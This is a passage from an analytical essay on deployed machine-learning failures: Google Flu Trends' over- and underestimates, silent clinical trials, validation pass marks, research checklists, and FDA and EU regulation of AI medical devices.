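*Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data* (Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2009) describes how staff from Google and the CDC built the first model. They took the 50 million most common searches in the United States and calculated each one's weekly share of all searches. They then tested how well each search alone could reproduce the CDC's past flu figures in nine regions, which meant fitting 450 million small models.

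They ranked the searches by fit and tried adding together different numbers of them from the top of the list. The best 45 combined gave the most accurate estimates for weeks held out of the fitting. Most of the 45 concerned flu symptoms, complications or remedies. The final model had one input:

logit(P) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(Q) + ε

P is the share of doctor visits that involve flu-like illness, Q is the share of searches that match any of the 45, and ε is the error. The logit of P is the natural logarithm of P / (1 − P), which keeps the estimates between 0% and 100%. (P is itself a proxy label, since Ortiz, Zhou and colleagues (2011), in *Monitoring Influenza Activity in the United States*, point out that flu-like illness does not always track actual flu infections.)

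Ginsberg and colleagues fitted the two β's to 1,152 data points, one for each of 128 weeks in nine regions. They then tested the model on 42 later weeks they had not used before. Its estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures, where 1 is perfect.

That was a proper test on a later period, but its narrow coverage mattered within a year. The 1,152 points came from only four winters, and the test added one more ordinary flu season. The CDC had supplied no figures for weeks outside flu season, so the team could not fit or check the model's summer estimates.

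### The pandemic that began in spring

In April 2009 a new flu virus, H1N1 or "swine flu", began to spread in the United States. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) compared Google's estimates with official figures. At the peak of the first wave, 2.7% of doctor visits involved flu-like illness, but Google's highest estimate was 1.5%. Over the whole wave, Google's model detected about 3% of the flu-like illness above the normal seasonal level.

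Google released a new model that September. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011) explains that it used about 160 search terms instead of about 40, and that Google chose them with the help of data from the first wave. Searches for complications such as pneumonia fell from 42% of the old model's search volume to 6% of the new one's, while searches for flu symptoms rose from 8% to 69%.

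The new model reproduced the first wave well, but this is weak evidence of its accuracy because Google had trained it on those weeks. The autumn wave was a fairer test, and the model did well there too, estimating a peak of 7.1% compared with the CDC's 7.7%.

Cook and colleagues, who worked at Google and the CDC, concluded that both models had performed well during the pandemic. They relied largely on correlation, which for the old model was 0.91 from March to December 2009. But correlation measures how closely two series rise and fall together, regardless of their size. If the true figures for three weeks are 2%, 4% and 6% and a model estimates 1%, 2% and 3%, the correlation is a perfect 1 even though every estimate is half the true figure. Cook and colleagues should have given more weight to the old model's typical error, which they reported had tripled.

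### Two years of estimates that were too high

The earlier model had underestimated flu. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) found in *The Parable of Google Flu* that the new model overestimated it in 100 of the 108 weeks from 21 August 2011 to 1 September 2013.

The worst weeks came in the winter of 2012–13. The figures in the table are from Google's own account of the failure, *Google Disease Trends* (Copeland, Romano and colleagues, 2013). The last column shows what the same method would have estimated if Google had retrained it on data from 2003 to 2012.

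| Week starting | CDC figure | Google Flu Trends | Same method, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 December 2012 | 6.07% | 7.90% | 6.17% |
| 30 December 2012 | 4.65% | 8.62% | 6.38% |
| 6 January 2013 | 4.33% | 10.11% | 7.62% |
| 13 January 2013 | 4.52% | 10.56% | 8.21% |
| 20 January 2013 | 4.22% | 9.41% | 7.44% |

Accounts differ on whether Google's peak estimate was almost double or more than double the official figure, but both can be right. Google's peak was about 1.7 times the CDC's peak, but the CDC's peak came three weeks earlier. In the week of Google's peak, its estimate was 2.3 times the CDC's.

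Copeland and colleagues write that Google cared mainly about the timing of a season's start and peak, and less about the number of cases. But by the measure Olson and colleagues used, Google's estimates also got the timing wrong, putting the start of the season eight weeks too early in both 2011–12 and 2012–13.

Google evaluated the Flu Trends model after every season, measuring its error in percentage points. For the first week of 2012, the model estimated 2.86% when the CDC reported 1.74%. That is an error of only about 1.1 percentage points, but the estimate was 64% too high, which looks much more like a warning.

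### Winter searches, news coverage and a changing search page

The first proposed cause is that the original model had partly learned to detect winter rather than flu. With 50 million candidate search terms and only four winters of data, some terms were bound to match the flu figures by chance. "High school basketball" was among the 100 best matches because the basketball season coincides with flu season. Lazer and colleagues say the developers removed such terms by hand. Ginsberg and colleagues, however, describe a cut-off based only on fit, and none of the 45 terms that met it was plainly unrelated to flu.

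Searches for bronchitis can depend more on the winter season than on flu. Cook and colleagues found that during the 2009 H1N1 pandemic, searches for "symptoms of flu" continued to track doctor visits, while searches for symptoms of bronchitis and pneumonia were well below the level those visits implied. This is good evidence that the choice of search terms contributed to the 2009 underestimate, although H1N1 may also have caused fewer complications. Those terms can't easily explain the later overestimates, because Google had replaced most of them by then.

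Google blamed the overestimates on news coverage, which it thought had led worried but healthy people to search for flu. Ginsberg and colleagues had warned in 2009 that this could happen. Searches for one of the model's terms rose immediately after *The New York Times* printed it in 2008, which is direct evidence that publicity can affect the model. Google had designed its software for removing sudden spikes to handle news stories that last three to seven days, but the surge in 2012–13 lasted all season.

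News coverage probably added to the error that winter, but it doesn't explain the large overestimates a year earlier. In *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* (2014), Lazer and colleagues also object that Google's chart of news coverage seems to start only in 2010, which leaves out the bird flu and swine flu scares. They argue that the 2009 model coped with both, but Google had trained that model on data from both scares, which weakens the argument.

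Lazer and colleagues think changes to Google's search engine are a more likely cause. In June 2011 Google announced that it had started suggesting related searches, and in February 2012 it announced that it was listing possible diagnoses for people who searched for symptoms such as fever. Either change could increase flu searches without an increase in flu cases.

Suppose the model estimates that 4% of doctor visits involve flu-like illness. Google then adds a link to flu treatments. Half the people who search for flu click on it, and each click adds a search that the model counts, so Q rises by half. If β₁ is 1, the estimated odds of a flu-like visit also rise by half, and the estimate goes from 4% to about 5.9%, although nobody else has fallen ill.

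This would be a distribution shift caused by the model's own operator. The evidence is suggestive. The long run of overestimates began soon after the first change, and searches for flu treatments and for how to tell flu from a cold rose and fell with the model's errors. But the explanation remains a conjecture, because Google changed its search engine constantly (its blog listed 86 changes in June and July 2012 alone) and outsiders didn't know which terms the model used. Google could have tested it by showing the old search page to a random group of users and comparing how often they and other users searched for flu.

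### A forecast from two-week-old figures

Health officials who didn't trust Google could have estimated the current level of flu from the CDC's latest published figures. The simplest version of this is

flu this week = α + β × flu two weeks ago

where α and β come from past seasons. Lazer and colleagues tested a slightly fuller version that used several past weeks and the time of year. They also tested a combined model that added Google's estimate and its recent errors.

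| Method | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends alone | 0.486 |
| Past CDC figures and time of year | 0.311 |
| Both, with a correction for Google's recent errors | 0.232 |

The forecast from old figures had an error 36% smaller than Google's, without any search data. Combining the old figures with Google's estimates reduced the error by another quarter, so the searches contained information that the old figures lacked. Google's errors also lasted for weeks. If its estimate was three points too high two weeks ago, it is probably too high today, and the combined model can subtract some of the excess.

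Google Flu Trends was meant to be faster than the CDC, so it was useful to officials only if it was more accurate than a simple forecast they could make themselves from the CDC's earlier figures. A high correlation with the CDC's figures doesn't establish that, because flu usually changes slowly and last month's figures also correlate with this month's. Lazer and colleagues cite a 2010 study, from before the long run of overestimates, which found that Google's model was not much better than a simple projection.

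The comparison is slightly unfair to Google because a two-year average includes many quiet weeks, when old figures work well. Old figures are least useful when an outbreak suddenly takes off, which is when officials most need a warning. Google's model could in principle have been worth having for those weeks alone, but it missed the one new pandemic that occurred while it was running.

### Why the model needed regular correction

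Across the five weeks in the table of Google's worst errors, yearly retraining would have cut the average error from 4.6 points to 2.4. The estimates would still have been poor, so retraining once a year would not have been enough.

Google's accounts of how often it updated the model conflict. Cook and colleagues wrote in 2011 that Google updated its models every year. Copeland and colleagues wrote in 2013 that it hadn't, because the 2009 model had "performed quite well". Stefansen (2014) again described yearly retraining in *Google Flu Trends gets a brand new engine*. The 2013 account is the most believable because it is the most specific and the least flattering to Google.

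A simple alarm could have prompted Google to investigate sooner. Google Flu Trends overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks. The other eight weeks could split those 100 into at most nine runs, so at least one run lasted 12 weeks or more. The CDC's figures arrived within two weeks, so a rule that called for an investigation after eight overestimates in a row would have been triggered at least once.

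Later research supports correcting the estimates continuously. Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, adjusted each estimate using official figures and Google's own estimates from the previous three weeks. This reduced the mean squared error by 44% over five seasons and by 80% in 2012–13. The corrected estimates were also more accurate than the partial figures the CDC had in real time. Santillana (2014) went further and proposed a model that selects search terms automatically and updates every week.

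All these corrections need official figures. Stefansen suggested that Flu Trends could be especially helpful in countries without official flu tracking, but in those countries nobody could have noticed the estimates drifting or corrected them. In practice, Copeland and colleagues explain, the lack of such figures limited which countries Google could cover.

### Google's repairs and the end of the site

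For the 2013–14 season, Google reduced the influence of searches that rose with news coverage and announced a different statistical method, elastic net, which gives each search term its own weight. Elastic net would have estimated 5.82% instead of 10.56% for the worst week of the previous winter, though Google chose it after seeing that winter's results.

According to the follow-up by Lazer and colleagues, the estimates improved but were too high in 23 of the next 31 weeks, and their peak was about 30% too high. The average error fell to 0.211 points. A forecast based on past CDC figures and the time of year had an average error of 0.233 points, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Adding the CDC's figures and Google's recent errors to Google's estimates reduced the average error to 0.085 points.

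Outsiders also had trouble checking Google's work. Lazer and colleagues found that a file of past estimates labelled as the 2009 model's actually came from the 2008 model. When they tried to report a problem, the website's feedback form carried a notice that Google could not reply. Google kept the search terms secret because it feared that publicity would distort them, as had happened in 2008. The concern was reasonable, but the secrecy meant that only Google could investigate why its model was failing.

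In October 2014 Google adopted the main recommendation and launched a US model that used CDC figures throughout the season. *The New Thing in Google Flu Trends Is Traditional Data* (2014) quotes David Lazer as calling the overhaul "great", though he still wanted to see at least some of the search terms. The site closed after one season with the new model. In *The Next Chapter for Flu Trends* (2015), Google said it would send its search data to the CDC and to research groups at Columbia University and Boston Children's Hospital. It told MobiHealthNews (*Google Flu Trends website shuts down*) that the change did not reflect a lack of confidence in the data's accuracy.

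The Flu Trends data were arguably better than the model. *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches* reports that adding the data to a constantly updated model based on past flu levels reduced its error by 16% to 53%. The head of flu surveillance at the CDC told Nature in 2013 that she looked at Flu Trends "all the time", alongside her other sources. Google's researchers have since returned to estimating flu from searches, according to Tom's Hardware's *Much maligned Google Flu Trends service gets an AI reboot*.

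### What Google promised and what it never required

Google's stated goal was an accurate, detailed and fast system. The estimates were fast, but they were inaccurate in 2009 and again from 2011 to 2013. The evidence for these errors is unusually strong because both independent researchers and Google's own staff reported them. If Google's 2013 account is right, the company also failed to follow its stated practice of updating the model every year.

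At launch, no one had verified that the model could detect a flu outbreak outside the normal season. Cook and colleagues say this could not have been tested, because no such outbreak had occurred in the years the data covered. Google could still have marked its summer estimates as untested on the website.

The Google Flu Trends team appears not to have required its model to beat a simple forecast. The 2009 paper compares the model's estimates with the CDC's figures, but not with a projection from earlier CDC figures, though the team already had the data to calculate one.

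The model also relied on the domain assumption that a given amount of flu would always produce about the same share of flu searches. Ginsberg and colleagues listed two ways this could fail, public panic and a drug recall, but not changes Google might make to its own search page. No public document required the engineers who changed the page to check the effect on the flu estimates, or even to tell the Flu Trends team.

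## How requirements are written, tested and enforced, and what that would have caught

The flu team wrote a list of ways its model could fail but left out changes to Google's search page. With REAL, the framework that Bennaceur and colleagues proposed for learned systems, engineers can lengthen such a list before launch. They search for conditions in which the system fails, then use each failure to correct the system or what they wrote down about it.

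### Searching for failures before launch

Bennaceur and colleagues demonstrated REAL on an automatic brake in a driving simulator. A learned model detects pedestrians in camera images, and ordinary software brakes when the model's confidence in a detection is high enough.

The engineers begin by listing conditions the car might meet, such as whether a pedestrian is an adult or a child, whether the weather is clear or foggy, and whether the pedestrian crosses from the left or the right. A program combines these into scenarios and runs them, favouring combinations that lead to collisions, late braking or needless braking. The engineers ignore failures in conditions outside the car's intended use. They group the other failures and identify the obstacle behind each group, where an obstacle is a condition that stops the system from meeting a goal. One obstacle was that children look small in the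 camera image.

The engineers can then retrain the model or alter the braking rule. They can also make the requirement more precise, for example by promising only gradual braking when the model is unsure. Or they can change the stated assumptions, for example by limiting the car to roads with a certain visibility. Then they search again for failures, because a repair can cause new ones.

With the original model, the car hit the child in every run of the scenarios that had exposed the problem. Bennaceur and colleagues tried several repairs.

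| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| A larger detection model | Average precision rose from 0.47 to 0.55, but the car still braked too late at short distances |
| Retraining on 1,000 labelled examples of children | Collisions with children fell to 0% in normal weather |
| Retraining on 50 examples of failures | Almost no improvement |
| Gentle braking from 30% confidence, full braking above 85% | Collisions with children fell to 8% (2 of 25 runs) |

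The gentle-braking rule prevented most of the collisions without changing the model. A team whose requirement covered only the detector's precision would have chosen the larger model, which didn't solve the problem. The rule may cause more needless braking, though. An earlier version with adjusted thresholds missed fewer children but braked needlessly more often, and the researchers don't report the number of needless stops under the new rule.

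Their explanation for the larger model's late braking, its longer processing time, also looks incomplete. The difference was 1.6 milliseconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about two centimetres.

The simulation is better evidence of how REAL works than of how much it helps. The 1,000 examples came from the same simulator as the tests, so the retrained model might do worse with real children. The original fog test used only five runs for each type of pedestrian, and even five successes out of five would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%. Nobody compared REAL with another method, and no real stakeholders took part.

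REAL also can't find failures in conditions that nobody thought to list. Bennaceur and colleagues give the example of a dog running into the road, which their experiment left out. The flu team could have listed "old search page" and "new search page" as conditions only if someone had already suspected that the page mattered.

Engineers could also misuse the freedom to change the requirement or the assumptions, since promising less is usually easier than fixing a fault. A rule against driving in fog works only if something keeps the car out of fog. The National Academies point out that the software that checks for fog may also use a learned model that makes mistakes. OpenAI advised against using Whisper in high-risk settings, but nothing checked whether users followed that advice.

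### Running the model in silence

In a silent trial, a model runs on live data from the hospital that plans to use it, but staff can't see its output. The hospital connects the model to its records or scanners, stores each prediction with the time it was made, and treats patients as usual. Researchers later compare the predictions with what happened to the patients. They can also count how many alerts staff would have received each day and how often the software crashed or lacked data.

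*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a silent trial at a children's hospital in Toronto. The model used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney had an obstruction that would need surgery. Doctors had agreed on a target of 90% sensitivity because missing an obstruction would be especially harmful, and the researchers set the model's threshold to meet that target.

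| Test | Kidney scans | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random fifth of the original data | About 330 | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| First silent trial | 523 | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| Same scans after the repair | 523 | 0.85 | 98% | 32% |
| Second silent trial, after retraining | 711 | 0.91 | 97% | 54% |

In the first silent trial, the model flagged every kidney. The researchers noticed that the new patients were younger and that the mix of left and right kidneys had changed, but giving the model this information raised the AUROC only to 0.51. Then they found that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. When they converted the new images to JPEGs, the AUROC rose to 0.85.

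The model worked only on JPEG images, but nobody had written down this domain assumption. A test on held-out data couldn't expose the problem because those images were JPEGs too.

The second silent trial covers only one hospital, but it is better evidence for the repair than the 0.85, which came from the scans the researchers had used to find the fault. Of the 711 scans, 75 showed an obstruction, so the model's sensitivity and specificity imply that only about one in five flagged scans showed a real one. Kwong and colleagues also compared groups and found 100% sensitivity for girls, but only six scans of girls showed an obstruction.

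A silent trial can also run long enough to show whether a model gets worse. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a six-month trial covering 1,052 admissions, for which the researchers calculated results month by month.

A silent trial would probably have caught the problems with the first Epic Sepsis Model at Michigan before any nurse received an alert, if the researchers had counted only predictions made before the first order for treatment.

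A silent trial would have missed what went wrong at Kenwood High School, where the principal acted on an alert that reviewers had already cancelled, because nobody receives the alerts in a silent trial. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a 2026 article, makes a similar point about laboratories. Silent use can measure accuracy, speed and technical reliability on incoming cases, but it can't directly show whether the software saves pathologists time. To test how staff work with a system, a hospital needs a small live trial and a school needs a drill that includes a cancelled alert.

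A buyer should also ask how a vendor ran its silent trial. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that a review by its researchers found huge variation in how teams run these trials and what they measure. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, another 2026 review, found little direct evidence of how hospitals monitor, adapt and retire their models after launch.

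### Pass marks set before the test

Local validation means testing a system on the patients and equipment it will be used with, through either a silent trial or past records. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) argue for its value in medicine in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*. A hospital should write down the pass marks before it sees the results. Otherwise it can persuade itself that poor results are good enough, especially if it has already paid for the software.

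For a sepsis alert, a hospital might write:

- At the threshold staff will use, the alerts must catch at least half of septic patients before anyone orders treatment.
- Staff must not have to check more than six patients for each true case.
- If the model fails either test, the alerts stay off.

These numbers are only examples, but they would have separated good results from bad ones. Epic's first model would have failed both tests at Michigan by a wide margin. At the threshold that caught 60% of patients, the second version would have met the limit of six at three of the four health systems Wong and colleagues studied, but not at Michigan, where staff would have had to check nearly eight patients for each true case.

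The threshold needs local testing too. According to Tuttle and colleagues, Epic recommended a threshold of 25 for a hospital's first evaluation of the new model. To catch 60% of septic patients, Michigan would have needed a lower threshold, while Emory could have used a higher one.

The hospital must also specify who counts as septic. The results of Dutta and colleagues varied so much with the definition that the same software could pass under one and fail under another.

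Small hospitals may not have enough patients for a useful test. To estimate a sensitivity of about p to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, a hospital needs roughly

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

septic patients. For a sensitivity of 60% and a margin of five percentage points, n is 369. If 5% of patients have sepsis, the hospital needs records from about 7,400 stays. Several small hospitals could pool their data, but then differences between them might go unnoticed.

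There is strong evidence that sepsis models need local tests. *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found that models often did well within individual studies, but their performance in new populations remained uncertain. There is less evidence about how often hospitals reject a product because it fails to meet a written pass mark.

If Rite Aid had checked its pilot against a written limit on false matches, it would probably have discovered the ones the FTC alleges. A single test would have missed the later failure of Google Flu Trends, because the system did well on new data at first. To catch that failure, Google would have had to keep repeating the test and decide in advance how large an error would make it withdraw the estimates.

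### Checklists for research

Scientists seldom have a customer who can refuse a faulty model, so journals and reviewers must do much of the checking. In 2024, Kapoor, Narayanan and 17 other researchers published REFORMS, a checklist of 32 questions for studies that use machine learning. It covers a study's goals, data, methods, performance measures and limits. To guard against leakage, researchers have to explain how they kept training and test data apart at every step, and why each input is legitimate.

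The checklist might well have caught the fault in the cancer microbiome study. An honest answer about keeping training and test data apart would have revealed that the researchers had normalised all their samples together. They might not have seen this as a problem, but a reviewer reading the answer would have had reason to ask for the test with all-zero data.

The evidence for checklists is indirect. Reviewers who looked for leakage have found it in hundreds of papers, so it is worth asking about. But those reviewers were checking other people's work, and researchers who fill in a checklist about their own may repeat the belief that led to the error. Nobody could have found the leakage in the civil war papers without the code, so a journal should ask for the code along with the completed checklist.

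REFORMS, a general checklist for machine learning, would probably have missed the main problem at the A-Lab, because it doesn't cover whether a known disordered crystal could produce the same X-ray pattern. It might have caught the researchers' smaller error of accidentally including a target compound in the training data.

### What regulators check before a device goes on sale

Hospitals and journals can choose whether to use these checks, but manufacturers of medical devices in the United States have to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Most AI devices go through 510(k) clearance, in which the manufacturer has to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. This doesn't always require a study in patients. The older device may have had little testing, and the manufacturer can even base the comparison on a device that its maker has voluntarily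 recalled.

*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) examined the FDA's public summaries for 903 AI devices and found that 97.1% had gone through this process. The summaries reported a clinical study for 505 devices, but only 12 of these studies were randomized. Another 41 were prospective, meaning they followed new patients, and 193 used past data. The summaries didn't specify the design of the remaining 259.

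Two studies have since looked at whether untested devices are more likely to be recalled. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 devices to the FDA's recall database. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them, for a total of 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for all 510(k) devices. After adjusting for company type, year of clearance and medical specialty, they found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

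*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed Windecker's 903 devices from authorization to recall. Its unadjusted figures look similar.

| Clinical study in the FDA summary | Devices | Recalled | Share recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 | 2.6% |
| None | 218 | 17 | 7.8% |
| Not stated | 180 | 13 | 7.2% |

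It is tempting to conclude that testing would have prevented most of these recalls, but untested devices may differ in other ways. Ren and colleagues found that manufacturers recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware, but only 2.1% of those that were software alone. Suppose testing makes no difference at all, and that half of untested devices include hardware, compared with a tenth of tested ones. The expected recall rates are then

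untested: 0.5 × 12.1% + 0.5 × 2.1% = 7.1%

tested: 0.1 × 12.1% + 0.9 × 2.1% = 3.1%

The proportions of hardware are invented, but they produce a gap nearly as large as the real one.

Lee and colleagues didn't adjust for hardware. When Ren and colleagues adjusted for it and many other factors, the association became much weaker. They estimated that a typical device had a 4.9% risk of recall within a year without a clinical study and 3.7% with one. Devices whose summaries didn't state whether there had been a study were recalled at 1.39 times the rate of devices with a study, but the 95% interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with no difference.

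The method may also have hidden part of a real effect. It shrinks weak associations towards zero, because with only 43 recalls many apparent patterns will be due to chance. It also adjusts for problems that users and manufacturers reported after launch. If poor testing leads to those problems, and the problems lead to recalls, the adjustment removes some of the effect of poor testing from the estimate.

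A recall also requires someone to notice a fault and act on it. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in the study by Lee and colleagues but accounted for 92% of the recalls. The researchers suggest that investors may push these companies to launch devices too early. Large companies may also have more devices in use and more staff to investigate complaints. A study of accuracy wouldn't prevent every recall, because diagnostic or measurement errors caused only 109 of the 182 recalls. Most of the rest involved delays or loss of function, physical hazards or biochemical hazards.

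### Three devices out of 1,357

Even an accurate device may not make patients healthier. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues looked for trials of every AI device the FDA had authorized by 5 December 2025 (*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, 2026). They linked 34 to registered trials. In 28 of these trials, the main measure was diagnostic accuracy or another substitute for patients' health. Three measured effects on work, such as efficiency, and three measured outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or the ability to live normally.

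Three is probably too low. The researchers found the trials through registration numbers on the FDA's summary pages and searched for published outcome studies by device name, so they could have missed trials that the summaries didn't mention or papers that used another name. Windecker and colleagues had already counted 53 devices with prospective or randomized studies in a smaller set, although some of those studies may not have been registered. The paper also describes all 34 trials as prospective, but its table lists four as retrospective.

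But the true number would have to be many times higher to change the conclusion that few manufacturers have publicly shown a benefit to patients. Not every device needs such a trial. For software that measures the volume of a heart, showing that it is as accurate as a specialist may be enough. A product that claims to save lives by warning of sepsis needs evidence that patients get treatment sooner or die less often.

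Stricter FDA clearance rules also wouldn't apply to every product. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite the Epic Sepsis Model as a warning about untested AI, but hospitals used it without clearance.

### The law in late 2026

US law exempts from device regulation some software that only advises health professionals and lets them review the basis for its advice. In January 2026, the FDA revised its guidance on this exemption and widened the range of advisory software it doesn't intend to regulate. For devices that need authorization, FDA guidance recommends prospective trials but doesn't require them, according to Abulibdeh and colleagues.

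A separate federal rule, HTI-1, covers predictive models that come with certified health record software. Since January 2025, companies such as Epic have had to tell users about these models, including how they were developed and tested, but the rule sets no minimum accuracy. In December 2025 the US health department proposed removing the disclosure requirement as part of a wider plan to cut regulation.

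The best argument for removing the page of technical details is that a busy nurse is unlikely to read it, while the company has to keep it up to date. But a hospital committee could use it to find out that a model's labels came from billing codes before turning on the alerts.

Consumer protection law can't easily replace this kind of disclosure. Regulators used it against Rite Aid, Evolv and Pieces, but only after the products were in use. A law against deceptive claims also gives companies a reason to claim less, even if they do no additional testing.

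In the European Union, AI medical devices must comply with medical device law, and many will also count as high-risk under the AI Act. The Act will require their manufacturers to manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep records and make human oversight possible. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European Commission originally proposed the later date for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

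### Lighter or stricter rules

The delay responds to a real complaint about the regulatory framework. *Challenges and Recommendations in Regulating AI Medical Devices in the European Union* (Semedo, Valpaços et al., 2026) reviewed 70 academic articles, 62 of which described problems with it. Medical device law and the AI Act take different approaches to managing risk and monitoring products after sale. Manufacturers usually demonstrate compliance by following official technical standards, but the EU has none specifically for AI medical devices. Some companies use the FDA's guidance to help them through the European process.

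Unclear rules cost money, and they can keep good products from patients and leave bad ones in use for longer. Epic's second sepsis model was much better than its first, so a rule that delayed the update by a year would have left more hospitals with the worse model. MedTech Europe, an industry association, estimates that AI could save about 400,000 lives a year in Europe, but this is a poor argument against testing because the products will save those lives only if they work.

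The case for stricter rules is that voluntary testing has left large gaps. Hospitals often install models without validating them, and doctors can't tell from the public record whether most devices help patients. A manufacturer that pays for a long trial also risks losing sales to a competitor that skips one.

As a compromise, Lee and colleagues suggest a temporary clearance that lapses unless the manufacturer provides confirmatory evidence. This seems better than requiring a large trial before any product can be sold, since many recalls come in the first year and the first silent trial in Toronto took only five months. The regulator would have to be willing to take a popular product off the market if the evidence didn't arrive.

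Buyers could enforce some requirements without new laws by writing pass marks into their contracts. Pieces guaranteed its customers a maximum rate of severe hallucinations in its contracts, but a hospital would also need the right to check the rate itself. According to the FTC, Rite Aid's first contract for face matching came with no warranty of accuracy.
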